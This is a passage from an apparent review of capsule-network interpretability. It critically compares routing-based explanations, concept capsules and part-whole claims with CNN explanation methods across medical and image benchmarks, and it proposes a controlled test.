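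The "parse convolutional capsule layer" reduces the number of capsules towards the top of the network. It arranges $n$ capsules in a $\sqrt{n}$-by-$\sqrt{n}$ grid and treats their dimensions as the channels of an image. A 3-by-3 filter moves across the grid two steps at a time, and a second convolution mixes the channels. For brain scans, 784 capsules with 8 dimensions become 196 with 16, then 49 with 36, then 13 with 64. Each of these layers outputs predictions of what the parent capsules should contain.

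Sparse axial attention routing then decides how much each lower capsule contributes. It compares the predictions $\hat{U}$ with transformed versions $K$ of the lower capsules:

$$C = \alpha\text{-entmax}\!\left(\frac{\hat{U}K^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)$$

Here $d$ is the size of a parent capsule, and $\alpha$-entmax is a variant of the softmax that can return exact zeros. For scores of 1.0, 0.8 and 0.1, a softmax gives 0.45, 0.37 and 0.18. With $\alpha = 2$, $\alpha$-entmax gives 0.6, 0.4 and 0. The network itself removes weak links, so an analyst doesn't have to choose a threshold.

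The "axial" part of the routing applies attention to the dimensions within capsules, so that some properties can count more than others. The network adds the axial part's output to that of the sparse part, which makes the tree harder to read. Because the axial part also draws on the lower capsules, a coefficient of zero doesn't prove that a part had no influence on a parent. If the coefficients sum to one over the lower capsules, as attention weights usually do, the zeros limit how many parts a parent has but not how many parents a part has. *ParseCaps* acknowledges that its structure isn't a strict parse tree.

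After the last of these layers, the network splits. One branch forms class capsules, which give the diagnosis. The other forms one capsule for each concept and reduces it to a single number, and these numbers make up a "global capsule". For skin images there are seven concepts taken from the criteria dermatologists use, such as an atypical pigment network or a blue-whitish veil. When labels for them exist, a "presentation loss" makes the right concept capsules long:

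$$L_p = \sum_i z_i\max(0,\,0.9-\|\mathbf{u}_i\|)^2 + (1-z_i)\max(0,\,\|\mathbf{u}_i\|-0.1)^2$$

where $z_i$ is 1 if concept $i$ is present and 0 otherwise. A triplet loss places capsules and the concepts' written names in a shared space, and requires each capsule to be closer to its own name than the other capsules are. Without labels, the network learns only to classify the image and to redraw it from the global capsule.

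As the paper describes the two branches, the class capsules don't receive the concept values, which seriously weakens this design as an explanation. Removing the concept branch from a trained network would leave every diagnosis unchanged, just as removing the decoder would in the 2017 network. In X-Caps and Proto-Caps, the diagnosis at least passes through the attribute capsules, but *ParseCaps* computes concepts such as "blue-whitish veil" as a second output from the same image, so the diagnosis may depend on something else.

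### Results for ParseCaps

On brain scans showing three types of tumour, *ParseCaps* reached 99.4% accuracy, compared with 93.7% for DeepCaps, 92.2% for the 2017 design and 94.9% for the best CNN in the comparison. The dataset has 3,064 images from only 233 patients, so the accuracy could be inflated if images of the same patient appeared in both training and testing. The result is also little evidence about named concepts, because the concept labels were for the skin datasets.

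Two of the CNNs in the skin comparison, Coherent CNN and CCNN, also learn concepts. The accuracies, in percent, were:

| Model | PH² | Derm7pt | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| *ParseCaps* | 97.5 | 83.4 | 88.0 |
| Coherent CNN | 96.0 | 84.1 | 84.4 |
| CCNN | 93.3 | 84.3 | 84.0 |

PH² has 200 images, so *ParseCaps*' lead over Coherent CNN there is at most three images. On Derm7pt, both CNNs did slightly better than *ParseCaps*. Its best result is the larger lead on the combined data, but the models were compared only on diagnosis, not on how well they identify the concepts.

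For the concepts, *ParseCaps* reports an "explanation error", the distance between predicted and true concepts, on PH²:

| Training loss | Accuracy | Explanation error |
|---|---|---|
| Classification only | 94.9% | 4.02 |
| With presentation loss | 95.0% | 3.93 |
| With triplet loss | 97.3% | 1.13 |
| With both | 97.5% | 0.98 |

Nearly all the improvement comes from the triplet loss. The presentation loss, which directly trains concept capsules to be active when their concept is present, has little effect by itself. The scale of the error is puzzling, because the Euclidean distance between two lists of seven values between 0 and 1 can't exceed 2.65. Without a clear scale or a CNN's error for comparison, an error of 0.98 doesn't show that the concepts are accurate.

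The other tests support the architecture only weakly. In a small network trained on MNIST, the new routing reached 98.7%, dynamic routing 98.4% and ordinary attention routing 98.2%. The 98.7% comes from the table, but the text gives 99.0%, and the difference is as large as the lead over dynamic routing. The new routing needed far less computation, using less than 1% of the operations. On AffNIST, *ParseCaps* reached 84.3%, against 79.0% for a capsule network without the tree structure and 66.0% for a CNN. The last two figures match those Sabour and colleagues published for their own networks in 2017, so the networks compared may have differed in more than the tree structure.

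The remaining evidence for the concepts comes from heatmaps. The concept capsules' heatmaps cover skin lesions, while those of a network without the tree structure mostly follow edges. But covering the lesion doesn't show whether a capsule stands for irregular streaks or irregular dots, since both lie inside it.

*ParseCaps* tested the version without concept labels on everyday photographs, and people named each capsule by looking at the images that activated it most. They found capsules for vertical lines, animal faces, green things and left-facing birds with pointed beaks, though the bird capsule also responded to slippers. As in iCaps, the capsules were named after the fact. *ParseCaps* did not test this version on medical images, partly because the team lacked the medical knowledge to name the capsules.

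### Routes whose names are fixed by their inputs

Naming a capsule is easier if its input is already known. *Multimodal Routing* (Tsai, Ma and colleagues, 2020) predicts sentiment and emotion from videos of people speaking, using text, sound and vision. Its lower layer has seven nodes: one for each source, one for each pair of sources and one for all three. Routing connects these nodes to higher ones that stand for labels such as "happy" or "sad".

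The score for label $j$ is a sum over the seven nodes:

$$\text{score}_j = \sum_i p_i\,r_{ij}\,\bigl(\mathbf{o}_j\cdot \mathbf{W}_{ij}\mathbf{f}_i\bigr)$$

Here $\mathbf{f}_i$ is the node's feature vector, $p_i$ measures how active the node is, $r_{ij}$ is the routing coefficient and $\mathbf{o}_j$ contains the output weights. Each term is the exact contribution of one node. But Tsai and colleagues focus on $p_i$ and $r_{ij}$ when they interpret the model, and leave out the part in brackets. That part can be negative, so text could have a large coefficient for "happy" and still count against "happy".

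They treat each clip's coefficients as an explanation of that clip, and average the coefficients over the dataset, with 95% confidence intervals, to describe the whole model. A narrow interval shows that the average coefficient is known precisely, but not that the predictions depend on that coefficient.

Routing improved accuracy here. The full model chose the right one of seven sentiment levels in 51.6% of cases, compared with 50.6% after a single routing pass and 48.6% when it added the features without coefficients, though the best model without routing reached 51.8%. For recognising anger on another dataset, the full model reached 87.9%, compared with 83.5% after one pass and 85.2% without coefficients. Coefficients therefore seem more useful for combining different kinds of data than for most of the single-object images on which researchers tested uniform routing.

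A node may still not represent what its name suggests. The node for all three sources receives text, sound and vision, but nothing forces it to use more than one of them. If it learned to use only the text, a large coefficient would still look like evidence of an interaction between words, voice and face.

### Checking the routes by hiding data

A clinical version published in July 2026 shows how this can mislead. *Multimodal Routing for Interpretable, Robust, and Auditable Clinical Prediction* (Hooman, Wu and colleagues, 2026) combines intensive-care patients' clinical notes, chest X-rays, and measurements such as heart rate and laboratory values. It uses ten routes because it separates, for example, X-rays interpreted in light of the notes from notes interpreted in light of the X-rays. For each patient and diagnosis, the coefficients add up to 1 over the routes, so each one is the share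 of a prediction's input that comes from its route. This makes them like attention weights and unlike the coupling coefficients of the 2017 network.

The model predicted death in intensive care and 25 diagnoses. Hooman and colleagues gave all the competing models the same encoders and training data, so the models differed only in how they combined the sources. For the diagnoses, the average F1 score was 0.50 with routing and 0.47 with the best alternative. Removing the routing coefficients lowered the score for diagnoses from 0.50 to 0.47 and the score for deaths from 0.45 to 0.37.

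To check the explanations, the researchers removed either the notes or the X-rays from the trained model's input, switched off every route that used them and rescaled the remaining coefficients. The F1 score for respiratory diagnoses, where the model gave X-rays more weight than for other diagnoses, fell by 22.5% without the X-rays. The score for metabolic diagnoses, where the model relied on measurements, fell by about 2% without either the notes or the X-rays. In these groups, the weights roughly matched how much the model's performance depended on each type of data.

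For acute cerebrovascular disease, which includes strokes, the weights were a poor guide to how much X-rays mattered. The route for X-rays interpreted with the help of notes had 40% of the weight, yet removing X-rays barely changed the F1 score, from 0.61 to 0.60. Without notes, the score fell to 0.12. The route's name correctly identified its inputs, but the notes evidently supplied nearly all the useful information.

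Hooman and colleagues suspect a shortcut, such as keywords in the notes. They may be right, but one would expect the model to depend on notes for strokes anyway, because a chest X-ray doesn't show the brain and doctors' notes describe symptoms like sudden weakness or loss of speech. Testing whether the model uses symptoms or an accidental keyword would require changing the text of the notes.

Hiding data also has the problem discussed earlier with deleting capsules, because the model learned only from patients with all three sources. When predicting deaths, it had an AUROC of 0.76 with measurements alone but only 0.70 with measurements and X-rays. (AUROC is the chance that the model ranks a random patient who died above a random patient who survived.) Adding X-rays made the predictions worse, so some of the losses probably come from unfamiliar combinations of routes rather than missing evidence.

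### The same attributes without capsules

A CNN can also have units that stand for named concepts. In a concept bottleneck model, which Koh and colleagues proposed in 2020, a network first predicts human-labelled concepts and then predicts the class from those values. If X-Caps is explainable because it is trained on concept labels and has to base its decision on those concepts, a concept bottleneck model should be just as explainable.

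The closest thing to a test comes from the Proto-Caps group. Gallée, Beer and Götz (2025), in *Hierarchical Vision Transformer with Prototypes for Interpretable Medical Image Classification*, trained a concept bottleneck model on the LIDC-IDRI attributes, along with HierViT, a new model that replaces capsules with a transformer. A transformer processes an image as a set of patches linked by attention. They copied the capsule results from the earlier papers. The accuracies, in percent and within one point of the radiologists' rating, were:

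| | X-Caps | Proto-Caps | Concept bottleneck | HierViT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subtlety | 90.4 | 89.1 | 94.7 | 96.3 |
| Internal structure | – | 99.8 | 99.0 | 99.8 |
| Calcification | – | 95.4 | 93.9 | 95.5 |
| Sphericity | 85.4 | 96.0 | 97.0 | 97.4 |
| Margin | 84.1 | 88.3 | 94.6 | 92.7 |
| Lobulation | 70.7 | 87.9 | 89.0 | 94.3 |
| Spiculation | 75.2 | 89.1 | 92.4 | 90.8 |
| Texture | 93.1 | 93.3 | 92.6 | 93.3 |
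| Malignancy | 86.4 | 93.0 | 91.6 | 94.8 |

The concept bottleneck did better than X-Caps on malignancy and on five of the six attributes they share. Against Proto-Caps it did better on five of eight attributes and 1.4 points worse on malignancy, which is less than the standard deviation between the five test runs of either model. (The near-perfect results for internal structure mean little, because about 99% of the cases have the same rating.)

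The comparison isn't fully matched. Proto-Caps left out nodules with an average malignancy rating of 3, which the 2025 paper doesn't list among its exclusions, and the Proto-Caps figures are the best of three runs. The published confidence intervals for malignancy don't overlap, but they are too narrow because they count several annotations of the same nodule as independent cases. Even so, the table gives no reason to think that capsules learn named attributes better than other networks do.

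The other papers tested this less directly. LaLonde and colleagues compared X-Caps with a CNN that predicts attributes, but they used copied figures and a different measure. *ParseCaps* compared only its model's diagnoses with those of the CNNs trained on concepts. None of these papers trained a capsule network and a CNN on the same labels and data split and then compared their explanations.

HierViT shows more clearly that this style of explanation doesn't need capsules. It offers the attribute scores and prototype images of Proto-Caps and adds a separate attention map for each attribute. It is also more accurate, but it works on larger images, starts from a network already trained on a million photographs and has 485 million parameters, so its accuracy isn't a fair measure of capsules. Prototypes may still help when labels are scarce. With fewer labelled nodules, the concept bottleneck's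 attribute accuracy fell more than HierViT's, and Gallée and colleagues think the lack of prototypes may be partly responsible.

The 2025 paper also reports a test that the X-Caps and Proto-Caps papers don't. Gallée and colleagues corrected HierViT's wrong attributes, one after another, and reran its malignancy prediction. Accuracy rose from 94.8% to at most 95.6%, so the attributes influence the diagnosis. But the diagnosis was still correct in 93.0% of cases where HierViT got sphericity wrong, and in 98.1% where it got texture wrong. An error in calcification was the only one that gave strong reason to doubt the diagnosis, which was then correct 52.6% of the time. HierViT passes whole vectors to its final step, as X-Caps does, so it can reach the right diagnosis even when the attribute it shows the radiologist is wrong.

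## Comparisons with convolutional networks

Comparing the explainability of capsule networks and CNNs requires examining both, but most of the experiments described so far examined only capsule networks. At least four studies looked inside both. Punjabi, Schmid and Katsaggelos (2020), in *Examining the Benefits of Capsule Neural Networks*, generated images that each network responds to strongly. Lin, Li and Ma (2018), in *On Learning and Learned Representation with Dynamic Routing in Capsule Networks*, tested how well each network represents the movement of a digit. *Capsule Network is Not More Robust than Convolutional Network* added a capsule network's decoder to a CNN. Chattoraj, Pratiher and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Scale Fruit Capsules*, compared heatmaps for photographs of fruit.

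In each study, both networks learned from the same class labels. The studies differ in what else they matched:

| Study | Images | Same for both networks | Different or not reported | Score for the comparison? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Punjabi and colleagues | MNIST | Approximate computing cost, visualisation method | Decoder, error rate (0.28% and 0.49%) | No |
| Lin and colleagues | Overlapping digits | Neurons in each intermediate layer | Accuracy | Yes |
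| *Capsule Network is Not More Robust than Convolutional Network* | MNIST | Parameters, decoder | Accuracy in this test | Yes |
| Chattoraj and colleagues | Fruit | Heatmap method, approximate number of parameters | Accuracy, depth, pre-training | No |

### Generated images of digits

Punjabi and colleagues trained the 2017 capsule network and a CNN on MNIST, then used activation maximisation to generate 100 images per digit for each network. To discourage unnatural images, they smoothed each image every 100 steps and kept its pixels within the normal range. Peer and colleagues used a similar method on their γ-capsules, but without a CNN for comparison.

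The capsule network's images of a 6 all had a closed loop and a curved tail. The CNN's images had only vague oblong shapes in the lower half. For the digit 1, the CNN produced mostly vertical lines, while the capsule network's images looked more like the different ways people write a 1. Punjabi and colleagues concluded that capsules capture more of what members of a class look like.

A control experiment by Punjabi and colleagues suggests that the decoder was largely responsible for the capsule network's recognisable images. When they trained the network without a decoder, its images of a 6 became noisy and much harder to recognise. Using a decoder trains the network to keep enough information to redraw the whole digit. The CNN had no decoder, and the researchers proposed adding one in future work.

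The outputs maximised in the two networks also differ. A CNN's softmax probability for 6 rises when the scores of the other nine digits fall, so the search may find an image that rules out the other digits without looking much like a 6. A capsule's length depends on the other classes only through the coupling coefficients. Maximising the CNN's class score before the softmax would make the comparison fairer. If the CNN does recognise a 6 mainly by its loop, an image with only a loop accurately shows what the network detects, even though a person would find a complete 6 easier to read.

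The other two experiments in the study used only capsule networks. In one, Punjabi and colleagues applied principal component analysis to the class capsules to find the directions in which their vectors varied most. Variation was spread most evenly over the 16 components when the network had both routing and a heavily weighted decoder. Removing the decoder changed the result much more than removing routing did. But the analysis gives the same result if all the capsule vectors are rotated together, so it can't show whether individual dimensions are readable.

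The last experiment improves on the 2017 method of changing a dimension and looking at the image the decoder produces. Punjabi and colleagues gradually transformed a digit and recorded how its class capsule changed. They then moved the capsule along its second principal component and searched for an input image that would produce the new vector. The resulting image depends on the classifying network, not on the decoder. The method reproduced changes in size, thickness and vertical position, but rotation worked poorly. For a 2, the tail and the top turned in opposite directions, while the rest hardly moved.

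Punjabi and colleagues call this ability to encode transformations a major benefit over CNN features. To support that claim, they would have needed to run the same experiment on a CNN. Any CNN layer with a manageable number of outputs would have worked.

### A CNN with a capsule decoder

*Capsule Network is Not More Robust than Convolutional Network* describes the missing comparison with a decoder. The researchers took the two convolutional layers of the 2017 network and added an ordinary fully connected layer with 160 outputs, in ten groups of 16. The sum of each group is the score for one digit. This CNN has as many parameters as the capsule network, because the 160 outputs need the same number of weights as the vote matrices.

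They trained the CNN with two kinds of decoder. An ordinary decoder receives all 160 numbers, while a class-specific one receives only the 16 for the correct digit, as in the 2017 network. Changing one number hardly affected the drawing with the ordinary decoder, but produced recognisable changes in the digit with the class-specific one. They had to change the CNN's numbers by up to 8, compared with 0.2 for the capsule network, but equal steps would not have been a fair test because a CNN's outputs have no upper limit.

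They also scored how many of the 16 numbers respond to one kind of change. For each test digit, they produced a series of images that differed only in, for example, rotation, and measured the variance of each number across the series. If $p_d$ is the share of the total variance that belongs to number $d$, the compactness score is

$$\sum_{d=1}^{16} p_d \log(16\,p_d)$$

It is zero if all 16 numbers vary equally and reaches its maximum if only one varies. The results were:

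| Network | Rotation | Horizontal shift | Vertical shift | Scale | Horizontal shear | Vertical shear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN, ordinary decoder | 0.0003 | 0.0016 | 0.0009 | 0.0004 | 0.0003 | 0.0007 |
| CNN, class-specific decoder | 0.0028 | 0.0038 | 0.0032 | 0.0052 | 0.0058 | 0.0022 |
| CNN, class-specific decoder and squashing | 0.0325 | 0.2010 | 0.3192 | 0.0146 | 0.0476 | 0.0506 |
| Capsule network | 0.0031 | 0.0107 | 0.0464 | 0.0026 | 0.0098 | 0.0021 |

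The CNN with squashing beats the capsule network on every property, by a factor of about 5 to 24. But according to the paper, this model is equivalent to a capsule network without routing, so the result counts against capsules in general only if the model is classed as a CNN. Otherwise it counts only against routing. The routed capsule network does better than the CNN that has the class-specific decoder but no squashing on four of the six properties, most clearly on the two shifts. The table therefore provides some evidence for squashed vectors but none for routing.

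None of these representations is compact in absolute terms. With natural logarithms, the highest possible score is 2.77, but the best score in the table is 0.3192, which corresponds to variance spread evenly across between 11 and 12 numbers. The capsule network's score for rotation corresponds to an even spread across almost exactly 16. Such an even spread would be surprising, so the scores may be on a different scale from the formula. If they do follow the formula, they support Tawalbeh and Oramas's claim that capsule dimensions are not disentangled.

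A high score wouldn't show that the properties are disentangled either. The network would get the maximum score for rotation, scale and shear even if all three changed the same single number. A better score would also measure whether different properties change different numbers.

The paper's robustness tests show that the capsule network's lead on transformed digits, which Sabour and colleagues reported as 79% to the CNN's 66%, depended on a weak CNN. A CNN with the capsule network's convolutional layers, followed by global average pooling (which replaces each feature map with its mean), reached 94.1%. This CNN had 5.3 million parameters and the capsule network 13.5 million, and both scored about 99.2% on ordinary digits.

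The same pooled CNN did much worse than the capsule network on overlapping digits, where knowing the position of each stroke helps. A different CNN, with fully connected layers and large filters, reached 97.1% on that task, against 95.2% for the capsule network. So the capsule network's accuracy on overlapping digits is not evidence that a network needs a parse tree for this task, even though it is the task that best suits one. No single CNN won every test, however.

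### Moving one digit across another

Lin and colleagues' result favours capsules. They trained both networks to recognise two overlapping digits, then made sets of test images in which one digit stayed still and the other moved. In one set, an 8 moved over a fixed 7 by up to four pixels in each direction, giving 81 images, one for each position in a 9-by-9 grid. A network that represents position in an orderly way should place these images on something like a 9-by-9 grid.

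To check this, Lin and colleagues recorded the outputs of an intermediate layer for each image and reduced them to two dimensions with t-SNE, a method that tries to keep similar vectors close together. This layer had the same number of neurons in both networks. If each pair of capsules has its own vote matrix, as in the 2017 design, the connections between layers also have the same number of weights in both networks.

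The Chamfer distance measures how far the points lay from the true grid by averaging the distance from each point in one set to the nearest point in the other. The mean was 0.313 for the capsule network and 0.394 for the CNN, with standard deviations of 0.10 and 0.16. Both standard deviations are larger than the difference between the means, so the capsule network's advantage is modest.

The Chamfer distance also does not depend on which image each point represents. If the 81 images formed a perfect grid in random order, the distance would be zero, even though the layout would be unrelated to how the digit moved. The published plots help because lines connect images with equal shifts, and these lines look more orderly for the capsule network. Correlating the distances between points with the distances the digit moved would test this order directly, and using the original vectors would avoid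 distortions from t-SNE.

In a second experiment, Lin and colleagues tested whether intermediate layers could be reused. They divided the pairs of digits into two groups, each containing every digit. A network might learn 7 with 9 and 1 with 8, and then have to recognise 7 with 8. They kept the lower layers fixed and retrained the last one or two. The capsule network lost little accuracy, while the CNN lost a lot.

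Lin and colleagues take this as evidence that intermediate capsules represent meaningful parts. But the CNN also lost accuracy when they retrained its upper layers on the same pairs it had already learned, so new combinations of digits can't explain that loss. Lin and colleagues suggest that the CNN's layers may have become more dependent on one another during training. Alternatively, its new upper layers may have been harder to train. Neither explanation requires the capsules to represent loops or strokes.

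Both experiments examine what a layer represents but don't explain why a network chose a particular pair of digits. They are still the best evidence from a direct comparison that a routed capsule network has a more orderly representation than a CNN of similar size.

### Grad-CAM on fruit

Chattoraj and colleagues' FruitCapsNet adds dilated convolutions, whose filters skip pixels to cover a larger area, to the 2017 design. They compared it with ten CNNs pre-trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Their hardest dataset has 10,639 web images of 19 kinds of fruit, often cut, bagged or partly hidden. FruitCapsNet reached 98.3% on it, and the best CNN, DenseNet-201, reached 95.6%. Some of the CNNs may have been poorly trained, because on an easier dataset ResNet-50 scored 49.9% while the deeper ResNet-101 scored 90.9%.

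To explain the decisions, Chattoraj and colleagues used Grad-CAM. Let $A_k(p)$ be the value of feature map $k$ at position $p$, $P$ the number of positions and $y$ the class score. Grad-CAM computes one weight per feature map and adds up the weighted maps:

$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{P}\sum_p \frac{\partial y}{\partial A_k(p)} \qquad\qquad H(p) = \max\Bigl(0,\;\sum_k \alpha_k A_k(p)\Bigr)$$

For a CNN, $y$ is the output for the class, but a capsule network can use the length of the class capsule instead. Chattoraj and colleagues traced the gradient from the class capsule back to the convolutional capsule layer.

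In the FruitCapsNet paper's examples, the capsule network's heatmaps cover the whole fruit, while DenseNet's follow the edges or extend onto the background. The paper attributes this difference to routing, which it says gathers evidence from all the parts that agree on the object's pose. The comparison consists of example images without a score, and it includes no capsule network with uniform routing, so it can't separate the effect of routing from the effects of other differences between the networks.

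Using the same heatmap formula doesn't treat both networks equally either. A standard DenseNet ends with global average pooling and a linear layer, so the gradient of its class score is the same at every position of a final feature map, and averaging the gradients loses nothing. In a capsule network with separate vote matrices for each position, a feature may raise the score in one place and lower it in another. If the two gradients are 0.5 and −0.5, their average is zero and the feature disappears from the heatmap, although both positions affected the decision.

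As with the light-echo maps, a heatmap that covers the whole object isn't necessarily faithful. If DenseNet identifies a fruit by its outline, a heatmap of the outline is correct. *ConwayNet* (2026) checks faithfulness by replacing either the object's pixels or equally many background pixels with noise, then measuring accuracy. In a CNN whose neighbouring units suppress each other, the heatmaps concentrated on the object, and accuracy was 60.5% with the object's pixels replaced and 96.3% with background pixels replaced. For an ordinary CNN, the figures were 74.4% and 67.0%, so the background mattered more. In a fully connected network, heatmaps also favoured the object but did not reflect what the network relied on.

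*AgroVisNet* (2026), a CNN that identifies leaf diseases, scores its heatmaps with an insertion test on 200 images. The test starts from an image with its content removed and restores the pixels in order of importance. A larger area under the confidence curve means that the pixels ranked as important restored the prediction sooner. Grad-CAM scored 0.932, a later variant 0.925 and a random order 0.902. The gain over random is small, which a few well-chosen examples would not show.

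FruitCapsNet's explanation also comes from a post hoc tool, the kind that capsule networks were supposed to make unnecessary. The gradients may pass through the routing procedure, but the heatmap doesn't show coupling coefficients or part-whole links.

### Explanations that CNNs already provide

A CNN that ends with global average pooling has a built-in explanation of its own. If $w_{jk}$ is the weight of feature map $k$ for class $j$, the class score before the softmax is

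$$z_j = \text{constant} + \sum_p \left(\frac{1}{P}\sum_k w_{jk}A_k(p)\right)$$

The term in brackets is the exact contribution of position $p$, and it can be negative. Contributions to a capsule's length also add up exactly, but they depend on coupling coefficients that change when a part is removed. In the pooled CNN, setting one position to zero leaves the other contributions unchanged. Both networks have the same limit below that layer, since each position summarises a large patch of the image.

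*An Algorithm for Routing Vectors in Sequences* (2022) presents exact addition as an advantage of routing and says that routing assigns credit "for free". Unlike ordinary coupling coefficients, its coefficients can be negative and so count against an output, but they still leave out the length and direction of the vote. *Keeping Parts Honest* (2026), about a transformer that divides birds and aircraft into parts, notes that exactness "would hold for any linear head".

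Maps of positions don't identify parts, but researchers can also train CNN filters to respond to particular parts. *Interpretable Convolutional Neural Networks* (2017) measures how consistently a filter's position relates to hand-marked landmarks, such as a bird's head, back and tail. A filter's position is stable if it always responds just below the head, for example, but not if it responds to the head in one image and a foot in another. The interpretable filters were more stable than ordinary ones in every comparison. Capsule researchers could apply the same measure to primary capsules, which would be much more informative than checking whether a capsule's heatmap lies somewhere inside the object.

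Filters can also serve as conditions in readable rules. The review *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) describes NeSyFOLD, which records whether each filter in the last convolutional layer is on or off for every training image. A second program learns logical rules from this table, and an automatic procedure names the filters. The rules then make the classifications, so they are faithful to the rule-based model by construction, though not necessarily to the original CNN. A rule can be easy to read but still hard to understand if it depends on a filter that responds to, for example, both heads and tails. A large set of rules is also hard to follow, even if the filters have good names.

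Prototypes, which Proto-Caps uses for lung nodules, also work with CNNs. *Post-hoc Self-explanation of CNNs* (2026) groups the features of a ResNet-34 into clusters and shows, for each region of an image, the most similar region of a stored prototype. A second map shows how much each concept matters to the classifier. The paper tests how well these explanations represent the network on handwritten digits, everyday objects and 200 bird species. Predictions from the proportions of the concepts matched the original network's performance. The regions are clusters of similar features, so they do not necessarily correspond to parts such as a wing or a beak.

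*FACE* (2025) extracts concepts from a network's intermediate activations, removes them starting with the most important, and measures how quickly accuracy falls. It then adds them back to a blank representation. *Soft-CAM* (2025), which makes CNNs for medical images self-explanatory, covers the most important 33-by-33-pixel patches and records how much confidence falls. Both tests resemble the path ablations on capsule networks, but they rank the units by claimed importance and measure the effect over a range of cut-offs instead of just one.

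These methods don't make an arbitrary CNN transparent, and many need extra training or a separate clustering step. But an advocate of capsules has to compare capsule explanations with the best available CNN explanations. Comparing a detailed interpretation of a capsule network with a single gradient heatmap of a CNN unfairly favors capsules.

### The limit of scale

Mitterreiter and colleagues cited best accuracies of 60.07% for a capsule network and 90.02% for a CNN on the full, 1,000-class ImageNet task. Ahmed and Torresani obtained the capsule result in 2019 with attention-based routing. The two networks weren't matched in size or training data, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of capsules alone, but it prevents a comparison of their explanations at equal accuracy.

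In *Masked Capsule Autoencoders*, Everett, Zhong and Leontidis (2024) trained a capsule network on photographs of ImageNet size, but with only ten classes at a time. They hid half of each image, trained the network to fill in the missing patches, then trained it to classify. This raised accuracy from 73.1% to 82.1% on Imagenette, whose classes are easy to tell apart, and from 55.9% to 61.8% on the dog breeds of Imagewoof. An earlier capsule network with self-routing scored 45.2% on Imagenette and 32.5% on Imagewoof. Networks with dynamic, EM or variational Bayes routing needed too much graphics memory to train on these images.

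The design that made this progress has less of the structure that was meant to explain decisions. Everett and colleagues built on self-routing, which doesn't use agreement. Each capsule sends votes only to capsules at the same location, and the class layer averages activations over all locations. Capsules that detect a nose in one patch and a mouth in another therefore can't vote for a shared face capsule in an intermediate layer. The network builds a separate small hierarchy for each patch, so its higher accuracy doesn't show whether a parse tree of the whole object would work at this scale.

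Researchers test explanations of CNNs on far more images than they use for capsule networks. *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025) evaluates variants of Grad-CAM on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images, using eight CNNs and four transformers, with random heatmaps as a control. The evidence about routing paths comes mostly from digits, small photographs and a few medical datasets. Even if capsule networks clearly succeeded on those images, their explanations might not remain readable with hundreds of classes and many kinds of parts.

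### A fair test

A convincing comparison would add the components of a capsule network one at a time. All the versions would share the same convolutional layers, training images and class labels, and have similar numbers of parameters:

| Version | What it adds |
|---|---|
| CNN with global average pooling | Its exact map of positions serves as the baseline explanation |
| CNN with vectors and a class-specific decoder | Pressure to keep enough information to redraw the object |
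| Capsule network with uniform routing | Squashed vectors whose length is the class score |
| Capsule network with dynamic or EM routing | Coefficients that change with the image |

Researchers would have to train several copies of each version until they reached the same accuracy, as *Capsule Network is Not More Robust than Convolutional Network* did at about 99.2% on ordinary digits. Stopping the better networks early may leave them undertrained, so adjusting network size would be a useful second way to match accuracy. The explanations should cover both correct answers and mistakes, because networks with equal accuracy can fail on different images.

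The images need part labels that the networks don't see during training. Bird photographs with labeled heads, backs and tails would work if the capsule networks could classify them well enough. Otherwise, artificial images with known parts, like those of *SynDaCaTE*, would be a better start than digits, since people don't agree on how to divide a 3 into parts. Researchers could check whether a filter or a type of capsule responds to the same part from image to image.

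Each explanation should assign every part a number for its effect on the decision. *Keeping Parts Honest* shows one way to check these numbers. It removes parts from 200 bird images and computes the rank correlation between the claimed contributions and the actual effects. It also removes parts in order of claimed importance and compares the resulting curve with the curve for a random order. The paper's method had a deletion gain of 15.7 points, compared with at most 12.0 for competing methods. After part of the trained model was randomised, the correlation between the new and old contributions fell to zero, as it should. This last check is needed because some methods produce plausible explanations even for a random network, as *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) explains.

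For capsules, the researchers would rerun routing after each removal and measure the gap in score between the predicted class and the highest-scoring other class. They should include images with covered parts in the training data for all the networks, and remove random parts of the same size as a control.

Comparisons must also vary the network and the explanation method separately. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) finds that a small transformer's explanations score much better than those of two families of CNN, but it uses attention to explain the transformer and Grad-CAM to explain the CNNs, so the advantage could come from either the network or the method. A fair test would apply one shared method, such as removing parts, to every network, then compare each network's built-in explanation with the results.

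Routing needs a further control that sets a trained network's coefficients equal, as Paik and colleagues did, but compares its decisions on each image before and after the change. If the decisions stay the same, the original coefficients can't be the reason for them, however well they match the labelled parts.

The remaining question is whether people learn anything from the explanations. *Multiple Additive Neural Networks for Structured and Unstructured Data* (2026) cites evidence that heatmaps don't necessarily let people predict how a CNN will treat a new image, and suggests capsules might help. To find out, researchers could show participants some images with a network's answers and explanations, then ask them to predict its answers to new images. A control group would see the same images and answers without explanations.

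Half of the new images should be ones the network gets wrong. Otherwise participants could do well by naming the object, and the test would measure their knowledge of birds. Detecting an improvement from 60% to 70% correct would take about 350 independent answers per group, and more in practice because answers from the same person are related.

If routed capsules did better in part removal and in people's predictions than both CNNs and the capsule network with uniform routing, the parse tree would be the reason. If uniform routing did just as well, any advantage over CNNs would have to come from the vectors. If the CNN with a decoder matched them all, that advantage would not require capsules.
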